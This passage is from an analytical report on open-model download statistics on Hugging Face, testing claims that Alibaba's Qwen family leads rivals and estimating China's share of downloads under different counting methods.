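Qwen leads in every row, so AIBase's claim would probably have been true of a fairer selection too, though Qwen's margin would have been much smaller than 43%. Downloads of open models were growing quickly, so Google's December count could also have been well above its yearly average. If Gemma had 20 million downloads and Microsoft's models had 7 million, the rivals' combined total would have been slightly higher than Qwen's.

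Lambert's original wording was stronger than AIBase's. "Every other organization we're tracking" covers all the other developers on the list, including Google and Microsoft, whereas the April report gives a total for only eight. The Interconnects heading above that sentence is worded more cautiously, putting Qwen ahead of "roughly the rest of the open ecosystem".

Lambert and Brand's cumulative figures allow a rough check of the stronger version of the claim. Between March 2025 and March 2026, total downloads for all tracked models rose by 1.70 billion. Qwen accounted for at least 845 million of this, because all Chinese models together had only 97 million at the start, and for at most 942 million, giving it a share of between 50% and 55%. If December was a typical month, Qwen had about as many downloads as all the other tracked developers combined, or somewhat more. Lambert wrote that Qwen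 was clearly ahead of all of them combined, which would be true only if the 15 developers missing from the comparison had far fewer than 26.2 million downloads between them.

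## Why Qwen's total is so large

Most of Qwen's downloads are of small models, and Alibaba has published many of them. In December 2025, five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had more downloads than all the models that Interconnects tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The five were Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a July 2025 update of the 4B model.

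Lambert and Brand made a similar comparison for February 2026 using six small Qwen3 models. They included quantized versions, which store the parameters at lower precision to save memory. These models had 32.9 million downloads, compared with 32.8 million for the same six developers.

These six models account for only part of Qwen's lead, although Lambert and Brand call the small models its driver. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads that month. Without the six, it would still have had 120.7 million, far more than the 71.2 million for all eight rivals combined, including Meta and DeepSeek.

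### Downloads by size

Lambert and Brand divide models into seven size classes and list the ten most downloaded in each, as of 23 May 2026. Adding up these lifetime counts shows where Qwen is strong:

| Parameters | Downloads of the top ten | Qwen models among them | Qwen's share of the downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 299 million | 4 | 62% |
| 1–5B | 844 million | 7 | 81% |
| 7–9B | 650 million | 4 | 45% |
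| 10–50B | 276 million | 4 | 40% |
| 50–100B | 87 million | 3 | 32% |
| 100–250B | 78 million | 4 | 20% |
| Over 250B | 119 million | 1 | 3% |

The Qwen models in these lists had 1.32 billion downloads, 88% of them for models under 10B.

The pattern is similar when Lambert and Brand count all the models they track. Models under 10B account for about 75% of downloads, and Qwen has 44% of that segment. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads above 250B. Lambert and Brand describe this as the only size class in which Qwen lacks a significant lead, but their top tens suggest that it also lacks one in some smaller classes. Meta's models have the most downloads between 50B and 100B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B alone has more than twice as many as the four Qwen models in its class.

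Small models are even more dominant on the Hub as a whole. In The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and models above 100 billion for only 1%. These percentages cover only models of known size, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on the same report. An October 2025 count of the 50 most downloaded accounts, published on Hugging Face, found that 92% of their downloads were of models under 1 billion parameters and 40% were of models under 100 million. The smallest Qwen language models have about 500 million parameters.

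The 83% figure therefore has little bearing on Qwen's lead. Most of those downloads are of models that Lambert and Brand exclude, such as the embedding models that search engines use. One of these, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, about three quarters as many as Hugging Face counted for the entire Qwen family. Among the models that Lambert and Brand track, those under 1B parameters probably account for no more than a tenth of downloads, and most of Qwen's downloads come from the next two size classes.

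Four of Qwen's rivals, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai (Zhipu), publish almost nothing below 70B, according to The AI Wire, while Alibaba and Tencent cover the full range of sizes. Nearly all the downloads for those four companies must therefore come from models above 70B, but the size classes above 50B account for only 12% of downloads in the table. Developers used to release small models first and work up. According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face says they no longer have to because better quantization tools now quickly let people run large models on their own machines.

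### Cheap hardware and a wide range

Hugging Face attributes the popularity of small models to cost, speed and the hardware people have. This explains why small models get more downloads than large ones, but not why so many of those downloads go to Qwen. Small models also have less of an advantage than the totals suggest. Lambert (2026), in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, compared the median models in the top ten of each size class and found that those from 1B to 9B had only about four times as many downloads as those above 100B. The same calculation with the lists from May gives a ratio between 5 and 13, depending on the classes compared.

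The number of models matters at least as much. Qwen has 15 of the 30 places in the three top-ten lists below 10B, and Llama has seven. These Qwen models average 77 million downloads, and the Llama models average 62 million. Qwen's total in these lists is 2.7 times Llama's, mainly because it has about twice as many popular models. The comparison leaves out less successful models from both families, but it suggests that a typical popular Qwen model gets only slightly more downloads than a typical popular Llama model.

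Llama and Gemma also come in several sizes, according to a guide to open models from the software company Red Hat (2026). Alibaba goes further by releasing several models at nearly the same size. Its seven models in the top ten between 1B and 5B include general models from two generations and two that also accept images. Someone who needs a small model for a particular purpose is likely to find a Qwen model that fits.

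### Frequent releases

Hugging Face reports that activity around an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, which favours developers who release often. Alibaba published Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, with updates and specialised models in between, and has kept up the pace since. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, received more than 13,000 likes on the Hub in its first month, a record according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's autumn report.

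Downloads follow a different pattern from likes. No model from 2026 was among the Hub's 25 most downloaded in the Summer report, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. Qwen's older models have also kept their place. Eight Qwen2.5 models account for 621 million of the 1,159 million downloads of Qwen models in the top tens below 10B, while six Qwen3 models account for 508 million. Alibaba's new generations have thus added to its total without displacing the previous ones. The larger Qwen2.5 figure does not mean that those models are more popular today, because they have had more time to collect downloads.

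Once a model is in a company's software or a popular set of instructions, people may keep requesting it long after they stop talking about it. A passage from the Summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, supports this. Users added 180 to 210 derivatives of Qwen models a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, so Hugging Face concluded that launches alone did not drive adoption.

Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, describes how such a lead can reinforce itself as more developers adopt the models and build more versions of them, which attracts new users. Rai adds that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud service to companies in Southeast Asia and Africa. That may make the models better known, but a company that uses Qwen only on Alibaba's servers doesn't need to download anything from the Hub.

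### Licences and quality

Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them. The Summer report lists this licence, the steady releases and the range of sizes as reasons so many people build on Qwen. In Interconnects' *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, Lambert predicted that Google's switch to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 would "massively boost adoption" and criticised the terms of Llama and earlier Gemma models.

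Such terms matter most to companies, whose lawyers have to approve them, and less to someone who wants to try out a model or test a program. For example, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct under a research licence that does not permit commercial use, and the model still had 89.4 million downloads by late May, the third-highest count in its class. Mistral and OpenAI have also released popular models under Apache 2.0 but remain far behind Qwen, so the licence can explain at most part of Qwen's total.

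In January 2026, Interconnects argued that Chinese models were adopted mainly for their quality, because they had been the best open models on most benchmarks for over a year. It considered licences, sizes and documentation secondary. This argument fits poorly with the downloads, because the models that lead such rankings are mostly large, and several of their developers, such as Zhipu and Moonshot, have few downloads. Quality could explain Qwen's total only if its small models were better than other small models. They may well be, but a ranking of each country's best model doesn't compare small models. Red Hat doubts that Qwen models have the highest benchmark scores and attributes their popularity to Alibaba's commitment to the open-model community, including clear instructions for running the models and an active account on X.

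### Research, teaching and automated tests

A student can train a model with half a billion parameters on one ordinary graphics card, and a researcher can repeat an experiment on it dozens of times. Two entries in Lambert and Brand's list of models under 1B are signs of such use. Pythia-160m, with 13.4 million downloads, belongs to a series that the non-profit EleutherAI built for studying how language models learn. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 21.1 million, is the version that Alibaba did not train to follow instructions, so it is useful mainly as a starting point for further training. However, both models also suit automated tests, and the public counts do not separate downloads for testing from downloads for research and training.

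Automated tests probably inflate Qwen's total considerably. When Longpre and colleagues counted each user at most once a day, DeepSeek had twice Qwen's share. Lambert and Brand suspect the effect is strongest for small models with an unusual design, because programmers can use one to check that their software works with every model of that design. This could explain why t5gemma-b-b-prefixlm, a little-known Google model with such a design, had 17.5 million downloads.

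Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is a more extreme case. Lambert found that it had 50.5 million downloads 30 days after its release in 2024, which raised the average for the top ten models in its class at that age from 0.57 million to 5.51 million. It is hard to believe that people adopted it about ninety times as fast as its most successful competitors. Lambert and Brand's cumulative series shows only 97 million downloads for all Chinese models combined by March 2025, so their filter for unusual peaks probably removed most of this burst. They did not apply that filter to December 2025.

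Automated tests and the large number of Qwen models are related explanations for Qwen's high download total. Each new small model gives programmers another option for their tests, and they are likely to pick one from a family they already know. Qwen's wide range of models is the best-supported explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the total comes from automated requests.

### The case of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct

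The most downloaded model in any of Lambert and Brand's lists is Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that accepts images as well as text. Alibaba released it in late October 2025, and by 23 May 2026 it had 206.8 million downloads, an average of almost a million a day.

Demand for cheap models that can read images cannot easily explain this. The same series includes a 4B and an 8B model, and neither reached the top ten in its class, so the 4B had fewer than 39.4 million downloads and the 8B fewer than 30.2 million. DeepSeek OCR, a 3B model that extracts text from images, took 180 days to reach 21.4 million downloads, even with one of the strongest launches in its class.

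Lambert and Brand list Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct as an outlier without giving a cause. It is one of the smallest recent models that handle images, so it would be a natural choice for testing software that supports such models. A company that starts thousands of short-lived servers, each of which contacts the Hub, could also produce such a high count. Both explanations are guesses, because the public counter does not show who made the requests.

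The model matters for AIBase's claim because it was already available in December. It is not among the five most downloaded Qwen3 models that Interconnects listed for that month. If that ranking included models that accept images, at least five Qwen models were downloaded more, so this one had at most a sixth of Qwen's 87.5 million downloads, or 14.6 million. In that case, Qwen would still have had at least 72.9 million downloads without it, more than the eight rivals' combined 61.3 million.

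This limit does not apply if the ranking covered only text models. At its average rate up to May, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct would have had about 30 million downloads in December. Without them, Qwen would have had 57.5 million, slightly fewer than its rivals. A December total that high for the model is less likely, because downloads of new models usually start slowly. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, had 2.4 million after 30 days and 6.3 million after 60. Most of Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct's downloads therefore probably came after December.

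### Correcting for size

Because small models collect so many downloads, a total reveals little about whether a large model has done well. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size at the same age. They call the result the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C10(b,t)

Here D(m,t) is the number of downloads that model m has t days after its release. C10(b,t) is the tenth-highest download count at that age among popular models in the same size class, b. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-placed model had at the same age. Lambert and Brand calculate scores at seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. They use the tenth-highest count because an average would depend too much on outliers such as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

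Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count for models from 1B to 5B at that age was 500,000. Qwen3.5-4B's score was therefore 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8.

The next table compares six models after 60 days. The tenth-highest counts for the classes above 5B are calculated from the downloads and scores that Lambert and Brand published.

| Model | Downloads after 60 days | Tenth-highest count in its class | RAM |
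|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 12.7 million | 1.45 million | 8.75 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.5 million | 475,000 | 13.68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.3 million | 1.5 million | 4.09 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 4.2 million | 730,000 | 5.74 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 3.2 million | 475,000 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 339,000 | 730,000 | 0.46 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has by far the most downloads, and GPT-OSS 120B has about as many as Qwen3.5-4B. After the correction, GPT-OSS 120B comes first, with more than three times the score of Qwen3.5-4B, which drops from third place to fifth. All four Qwen3.5 models score well above 1, so small size alone does not explain their success. DeepSeek V3.2 is last by either measure, although DeepSeek's earlier models dominate its class.

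The scores depend partly on where Lambert and Brand draw the lines between size classes. GPT-OSS 120B has few popular competitors between 100B and 250B, where the second most downloaded model had only 6.1 million lifetime downloads by late May. Measured against the class above 250B, GPT-OSS 120B would score 8.9 after 60 days, about the same as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

Scores also depend on the choice of comparison models and files. In Lambert's first version, from January 2026, the denominator was the median of a top ten, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 40 after 90 days. In Lambert and Brand's later version, which uses comparison data from May 2026, it scored 21.68 with almost the same number of downloads. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 went from 0.49 to 1.76 at 30 days, probably because Lambert and Brand had begun to add together a developer's different formats of the same model. Scores from the two versions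 are therefore not comparable.

Lambert and Brand's data give mixed support to their view that American models are relatively popular. They cite the high scores of GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which were 13.09 and 14.94 after 30 days, but GLM-5, a Chinese model from Zhipu, scored 20.21 over the same period.

A model's score can change greatly within months. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, for a score of 0.59, and Lambert and Brand present it as a disappointment. But their list from 23 May, a week before the model turned 180 days old, gives it 16 million. The tenth-highest count for its class at 180 days was only about 1.1 million, so its score would have risen to roughly 15. The cause of the surge is unknown. The metric corrects for a model's size and age but counts every request in full, so it can't be used to tell whether automated requests produced the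 surge.

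## Qwen's lead before and after December 2025

December 2025 was probably an ordinary month for Qwen. It had passed Llama in cumulative downloads the previous August, and its December total was close to its monthly average for that autumn and winter. Its lead over the eight rivals then grew quickly, and by February 2026 Qwen had more than twice as many downloads as all eight combined.

### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

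Lambert and Brand describe three periods, each with a different default choice for people building on open models. In the first, the default was the French company Mistral, whose models Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B accounted for 57% of all new derivatives in December 2023. The records start in November 2023, so Mistral's lead that year is based on two months of data.

Meta took the lead in 2024. It released Llama 3 in April and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and by August 44% of new derivatives were based on its models. The same models put Meta first in the download count in early 2025, and they still account for most of its total. Sixteen Llama models appear in Lambert and Brand's top-ten lists from May 2026, with a combined 537 million downloads. Llama 3.1 and 3.2 have 379 million of these, including 152 million for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

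Qwen's rise began with Qwen2.5 in September 2024. Lambert and Brand also write that Qwen became the main choice for derivatives as early as June 2024, but that date is less believable because they attribute that month's unusual peak mostly to spam, and Meta's share peaked two months later.

In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 and Meta released Llama 4. Qwen3 came in many small sizes, while the Llama 4 models all had more than 100 billion parameters. A year later, no Llama 4 model was in any of the top-ten lists. Google and Mistral also kept releasing models, but their standing against Qwen changed little.

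Meta lost the lead because Llama's download rate held steady after April 2025 while Qwen's roughly doubled. Llama gained at least 147 million downloads between March and August and 152 million in the following six months. Qwen gained at least 228 million and then 617 million over the same periods.

### When Qwen passed Llama

Lambert and Brand say Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, when Qwen had 325.4 million cumulative downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. Under their rule for labelling months, these counts end on 31 August, so Qwen must have moved ahead during August. Saying that Qwen had passed Llama "by October" is also correct, but the two were no longer close by then. Over the next six months, Qwen's lead grew by an average of 77 million downloads a month.

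The exact month when Qwen passed Llama is less certain than it appears from the two totals, because Lambert and Brand filtered unusual peaks out of the data before August 2025, probably including most of the early burst for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Without the filter, Qwen would have passed Llama sooner, unless the filter removed just as many downloads from Llama.

Praas and colleagues counted hundreds of millions more downloads for each family than Lambert and Brand did. They found more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand counted 476.0 million for all Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026. The smaller Qwen2.5 models were still well ahead, with 750 million, and Qwen also led in 2025 by Lambert and Brand's count.

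### Was December typical?

Lambert and Brand give Qwen's monthly downloads only for December and February, but their cumulative totals make it possible to estimate the average for the months around them:

1. Qwen gained 616.7 million downloads between 1 September 2025 and 1 March 2026.
2. December accounted for 87.5 million of these and February for 153.6 million.
3. That leaves 375.6 million for September, October, November and January, or about 94 million a month.

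December was therefore slightly below average for Qwen, even excluding February. This assumes that Qwen's last total dates from 1 March. If it dates from 27 March, which is less likely, the average for the other four months falls to about 57 million, and December was unusually strong.

Assigning downloads differently makes Qwen's lead in late 2025 look smaller. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) uses Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's 30-day counts, and credits every copy or adaptation to the developer of the original model, so a hobbyist's compressed copy of Llama counts for Meta. By this method, Qwen's share of language-model downloads was 7% in July 2024, 29% in September 2025 and 51% in September 2026.

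A 29% share in September 2025 is hard to reconcile with Lambert's statement that Qwen had more downloads in December than all other tracked developers combined. Qwen's share would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points in three months and then barely change for the next nine. More likely, crediting copies to the original developer adds more downloads to Qwen's rivals than to Qwen. Counted this way, Meta had 50.7 million downloads that September, about twice Llama's monthly average in Lambert and Brand's data. AIBase's narrower claim about eight rivals could still be true by this count, since those eight account for only part of the remaining 71%.

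AI models write The Stochastic Parrot's articles, so its numbers need checking. It reports 258 million downloads in September 2026 for nreimers, whose older model is behind some popular search models. That figure fits well with Hugging Face's count for the search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which was probably built on that older model and averaged 221 million downloads a month earlier in the year.

### February 2026

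By February the gap between Qwen and the same eight developers had widened:

| Month | Qwen | Eight rivals combined | Qwen's downloads per rival download |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 87.5 million | 61.3 million | 1.4 |
| February 2026 | 153.6 million | 71.2 million | 2.2 |

In two months, the rivals' downloads grew by 16% and Qwen's by 76%. Lambert and Brand warn that Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 in February may have exaggerated the difference. Judging by their figures, the new models seem to explain only part of it. The four Qwen3.5 models they followed had a total of 26.4 million downloads after 60 days. Even if all of these had come in February, they would have made up only two fifths of Qwen's increase of 66.1 million. Their actual contribution must have been far smaller, because they were available for at most four weeks that month. Qwen3.5-4B had only 751,000 downloads after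 two weeks. Other Qwen3.5 models would have contributed too.

Another part of the increase may have come from Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, the small image-reading model with an unexplained 206.8 million downloads by late May. If it had at most 14.6 million in December and no more than that in November, it had at least 178 million between January and 23 May. Nobody has published its February count, but spreading those downloads evenly gives a rough estimate of 35 million for that month, at least 20 million more than in December. Without those 35 million, Qwen would still have had about 119 million downloads, two thirds more than its rivals.

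Qwen's share of new derivatives also grew. From May 2025 it was at least 40% and rising slowly, and by February 2026 it had reached 69%, while Llama's had fallen to 11%.

### Changes below first place

Meta remained second in cumulative downloads, and DeepSeek overtook Mistral. Lambert and Brand date DeepSeek's move to January 2026, with 128.2 million downloads to Mistral's 124.3 million. Under their labelling rule, these totals end on 31 December, so DeepSeek probably passed Mistral during December, the month AIBase's comparison covers.

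Mistral still depended on its early models. Seven of its models appear in the top-ten lists from May 2026, with 132 million downloads in total. Two versions of Mistral 7B and the first Mixtral account for 111 million of these.

OpenAI rose fastest among the eight. It released its two GPT-OSS models in August 2025 (Lambert and Brand say September, but the model card they cite is from August). Its monthly downloads matched Mistral's by the end of the year and exceeded them by spring 2026. The two models had 106 million downloads by 23 May, up from 79 million in March, an increase of 10 to 14 million a month depending on the date of the March figure. OpenAI was still behind Mistral in cumulative downloads.

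Counting copies could reverse the monthly order of Mistral and OpenAI. According to The Stochastic Parrot, 70% of the downloads of Mistral models in September 2026 were of copies in other people's accounts, compared with 38% for Qwen and 8% for OpenAI. Including copies would therefore more than triple Mistral's total but hardly change OpenAI's. If the models in Mistral's own account had 8 million downloads a month in the spring, and the proportion of copies was similar then, Mistral's total would have been about 27 million a month, roughly twice OpenAI's.

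### Hugging Face's count for January to July 2026

On 14 August 2026, Hugging Face published its own totals for the first seven months of the year:

| Developer | Downloads, January to July 2026 | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 2,045 million | 292 million |
| Google | 418 million | 60 million |
| Meta | 227 million | 32 million |

Qwen had nine times as many downloads as Meta. The Next Web also reports 2,061 million downloads for Qwen with every repository included, so Hugging Face's selection of repositories changed the total by less than 1%.

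These numbers are much higher than Lambert and Brand's. They counted 153.6 million downloads for Qwen in February, and their cumulative totals imply about 88 million in January. If Hugging Face had counted the same way, Qwen would have needed to average about 360 million downloads a month over the remaining five months, more than twice the February figure.

Growth explains some of this. The Stochastic Parrot's percentages imply that Qwen language models had about 450 million downloads in September 2026. Other accounts' copies received 38% of those, leaving about 280 million for Alibaba's own repositories. If downloads rose steadily from 153.6 million in February to 280 million in September, Qwen's language models would have had about 1.3 billion downloads between January and July.

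That still leaves more than 700 million downloads unexplained. The most obvious explanation is downloads of models that Lambert and Brand exclude, above all the Qwen3 embedding models, which search programs load constantly. Hugging Face's monthly average for Meta is only about a quarter higher than Lambert and Brand's average for Llama in the preceding six months, so the change of method did not multiply every developer's count, and whatever raised Qwen's total so much must apply mainly to Qwen.

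The estimate combines three counts that follow different rules, one of them from a machine-written article, and a single burst of automated requests could distort it. It still shows that dividing 2,045 million by seven and comparing the result with December's 87.5 million would greatly exaggerate Qwen's growth.

### Alibaba's 3 billion

News outlets disagreed about which period Alibaba's August claim of more than 3 billion downloads covers. Rai, who had Alibaba's emailed statement, wrote that the models had accumulated these downloads "in the past six months". eWeek relied on Rai's account but called the figure cumulative and said it covered several platforms. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article that a Chinese trade-promotion body republished, also presents it as a cumulative total across all platforms, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

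Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, kept the six-month period but attributed the figure of 3 billion downloads to Hugging Face's report. Hugging Face had counted about a billion fewer downloads over seven months.

Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads fits the other numbers much better if it is cumulative. The Qwen team had reported 700 million downloads by January. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million for January to July gives 2,745 million, and two more weeks at the same rate bring the total to almost 2.9 billion by mid-August. ModelScope would then have needed to supply little more than 100 million for the total to pass 3 billion. If the figure covered only six months, other platforms would have had to supply roughly a billion. That is possible, since ModelScope serves a large Chinese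 market, but none of these outlets gives a number for ModelScope's downloads.

If 3 billion is the cumulative total, Alibaba's claim does not contradict Hugging Face's count, and it is almost 50% higher because the two figures cover different periods. Adding the 700 million and the 2,045 million gives only an approximate total because they were probably counted under different rules.

### Autumn 2026 and possible limits on access

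In September 2026, the latest month with shares by developer, Qwen had 51% of language-model downloads and Meta had 4.6%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's analysis. Over the previous year, total downloads had grown 2.8-fold and Qwen's almost fivefold, while downloads of Meta's models and their copies had fallen by 19%, to 40.8 million. Interconnects' *Open Models Dashboard* now updates its counts daily, which makes later changes much easier to follow than those of December 2025.

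Hugging Face counted more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen models in its autumn report, published on 30 November, according to 凤凰网. The count was 151,448 in August, so people added at least 150 a day on average. 凤凰网 also gives downloads for two new American models, 2.44 million for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and 1.25 million for Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is similar in size to Meta's model, had 12.7 million after 60 days. Muse-Glimmer-30B may have had less time to accumulate downloads, since the article gives its release date only as autumn.

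The Chinese government could also affect Qwen's lead. In August, The Next Web wrote that Beijing "has been weighing curbs on overseas access" to the country's best models. The article's only sentence on this names no official, agency or proposed measure, which is weak evidence for such an important policy. No such limit had stopped Alibaba from publishing by early December 2026, when Qwen's *Collections* page on the Hub showed it adding models from a new generation, Qwen4.

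A ban on new releases would probably reduce Qwen's downloads only slowly, because most of the Hub's traffic goes to older models and many people already download Qwen from other accounts. The licences would also make existing models hard to withdraw. eWeek reports that 59% of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026 had the Apache 2.0 licence and 22% had the similar MIT licence. Both let anyone pass on copies. Alibaba might introduce limits of its own, since The Next Web also reports that the company wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models.

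In January, Lambert wrote at Interconnects that Qwen's advantage "will take year(s) to unwind". Llama's history supports this for download counts, because people kept downloading its 2024 models long after Llama 4 failed to replace them. Meta's share of all downloads fell much faster, from 16% to under 5% in the year to September 2026, because nearly all the growth went to other developers.

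## How large the Chinese share of downloads is

The Chinese share of recent downloads on the Hub ranges from 17% to 62%, depending on which models a count includes and how it treats repeated requests and models that have no country. China is ahead of the United States in every recent count, though in one by little more than a percentage point.

### The published shares

Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026 (56% of the total), American models 723 million (35%) and European models 163 million (8%). A year earlier, the cumulative totals were 97 million, 177 million and 65 million. Subtracting these gives shares for the last year alone of 62% for China, 32% for the United States and 6% for Europe.

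In March 2026, Hugging Face reported a much lower share for China, 41% of downloads "in the past year". *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

The lowest shares come from Longpre and colleagues, who used Hugging Face's internal records. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, they found 17.1% of downloads for China and 15.8% for the United States. For all downloads since June 2020, the shares were 6.3% and 27.5%.

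Their study also has a public dashboard based on the Hub's public counters. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduced the dashboard's table for 2025, in which Chinese models had 2.7 billion downloads (44.2%) and American models 1.7 billion (27.9%). Praas and colleagues read a Chinese share of over 45% from the same dashboard in mid-December.

| Count | Period | Models | Repeated requests | China | US |
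|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand, cumulative | November 2023 to February 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Included | 56% | 35% |
| Lambert and Brand, last year only | March 2025 to February 2026 | About 1,500 language models | Included | 62% | 32% |
| Dashboard, from The Decoder | 2025 | All kinds, in their first year | Included | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 41% | 36.5% |
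| Longpre and colleagues, recent models | August 2024 to August 2025 | All kinds, created in this period | Removed | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Longpre and colleagues, all-time | June 2020 to August 2025 | All kinds, in their first year | Removed | 6.3% | 27.5% |

The 41% figure is the best known of these numbers, and journalists kept using it after it was out of date. At the end of July 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a Xinhua dispatch republished by Guangming Online, still gave it as the share for "the past year". In August, *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) presented it as the current share. The figure's data ended in February, and Qwen's downloads had grown quickly since then, so the Chinese share that summer was probably higher.

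### Models without a country

Much of the disagreement comes from models that cannot be assigned to a country. To protect privacy, Longpre and colleagues did not look for the nationality of individual users, and they labelled groups that exist mainly on the internet as "online" or "international". In their ranking of recent models, models from individual users had 33.8% of downloads and models from these groups had 23.8%, leaving 42.4% for all countries combined.

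Lambert and Brand have no such category, because every developer on their list has a headquarters. Their shares always add up to 100% for China, the United States and Europe. To compare the two studies, one can remove the users and online groups and recalculate the national shares:

| Data | China, all downloads | China, only developers with a country | US, all downloads | US, only developers with a country |
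|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, repeats removed | 17.1% | 40% | 15.8% | 37% |
| Public dashboard, repeats included | 44.2% | 56% | 27.9% | 35% |

This change more than doubles the Chinese share in the deduplicated data. In the dashboard data, it produces shares of 56% and 35%, the same as in Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals. That match is partly coincidence, since the dashboard covers 2025 and the share Lambert and Brand report for the closest twelve months is 62%.

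The calculation also suggests how Hugging Face arrived at 41% for China. That share and the American 36.5% leave only 22.5% for everyone else, yet Hugging Face also wrote that individual users and groups without a clear location account for about half of all-time downloads. Both statements can be true if Hugging Face removed repeated requests and then calculated the shares without those users and groups. Doing this with Longpre and colleagues' data gives 40% for China, 37% for the United States and 22% for other countries.

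Hugging Face could instead have used public counts and excluded no one. On the dashboard, China and the United States together leave 28% for everyone else, not far from 22.5%. But the American share there is only 27.9%, nearly nine points below 36.5%, so this explanation fits less well. Hugging Face gave no counting rule with its figure that would show which explanation is right.

### Repeated requests

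Leaving out users and online groups raises the Chinese and American shares in the same proportion, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Chinese models had 1.58 times as many downloads as American ones on the public dashboard and 1.59 times as many in Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals. With at most one download counted per user per day, the ratio was only 1.08.

Repeated requests therefore probably account for most of China's lead over the United States in the public counts. This agrees with the earlier finding that automated requests inflate Qwen's total more than its rivals'. Some of the difference between 1.08 and 1.58 may be real growth, because Longpre and colleagues' data end in August 2025, while the dashboard also covers the autumn, when Qwen was growing fast.

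Removing repeat downloads also raises the share of users and online groups, from 21% on the dashboard to 58%. Praas and colleagues give a likely reason. The account lmstudio-community publishes copies of models for LM Studio, a program that runs them on a home computer. People need to download each copy only once, so deduplication hardly affects these downloads. The dashboard's percentages imply about 6.1 billion downloads for 2025 alone, nearly three times the deduplicated total for more than five years.

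### Language models and old models

Lambert and Brand count only models that generate text, which make up a small part of the Hub. In a hand-labelled sample of popular models, Longpre and colleagues found that these models accounted for 20.3% of downloads in 2025, compared with 23.0% for models that generate images and 22.9% for models that search or sort texts.

Many of the popular search and sorting models are American, so leaving them out should raise the Chinese share. The effect seems modest once other differences are removed. Among developers with an identified country, and with repeats included, China had 56% of downloads across all kinds of models in 2025 and 62% of language model downloads over roughly the same year. The six-point gap also reflects the dashboard's age limit and the slightly different periods. Chinese companies are strong in other kinds of models too, which may be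 why the gap isn't larger. Praas and colleagues name AnimateDiff-Lightning, a video model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, among the models that drove downloads in 2025.

Most of the very popular old models, such as Google's BERT, are American, so the United States has a larger share of downloads in a count without Longpre and colleagues' one-year limit.

An all-time total also includes downloads from years when China had few popular models. The age limit does not correct for this, because some versions of BERT may have been less than a year old when they were downloaded in 2021. According to Longpre and colleagues, American developers had over 60% of downloads before late 2022. That early lead is the main reason the United States still has more than four times as many downloads as China in their all-time ranking. Lambert and Brand's cumulative totals start only in November 2023 and grew sixfold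 in their last year, so early downloads make up little of them.

### Who gets credit for a copy

When someone downloads a compressed copy of a Qwen model from another person's account, a count can credit either the uploader or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues describe an exact procedure for crediting the original developer:

1. Look up the model from which the downloaded one was made, called its parent.
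2. If that parent has a parent of its own, move on to that one, and repeat until reaching a model with no known parent.
3. Credit the download to that last model's developer and country.
4. If a model has several parents, follow only the one listed first.
5. If a model names no parent, or the parent is no longer public, credit the uploader.

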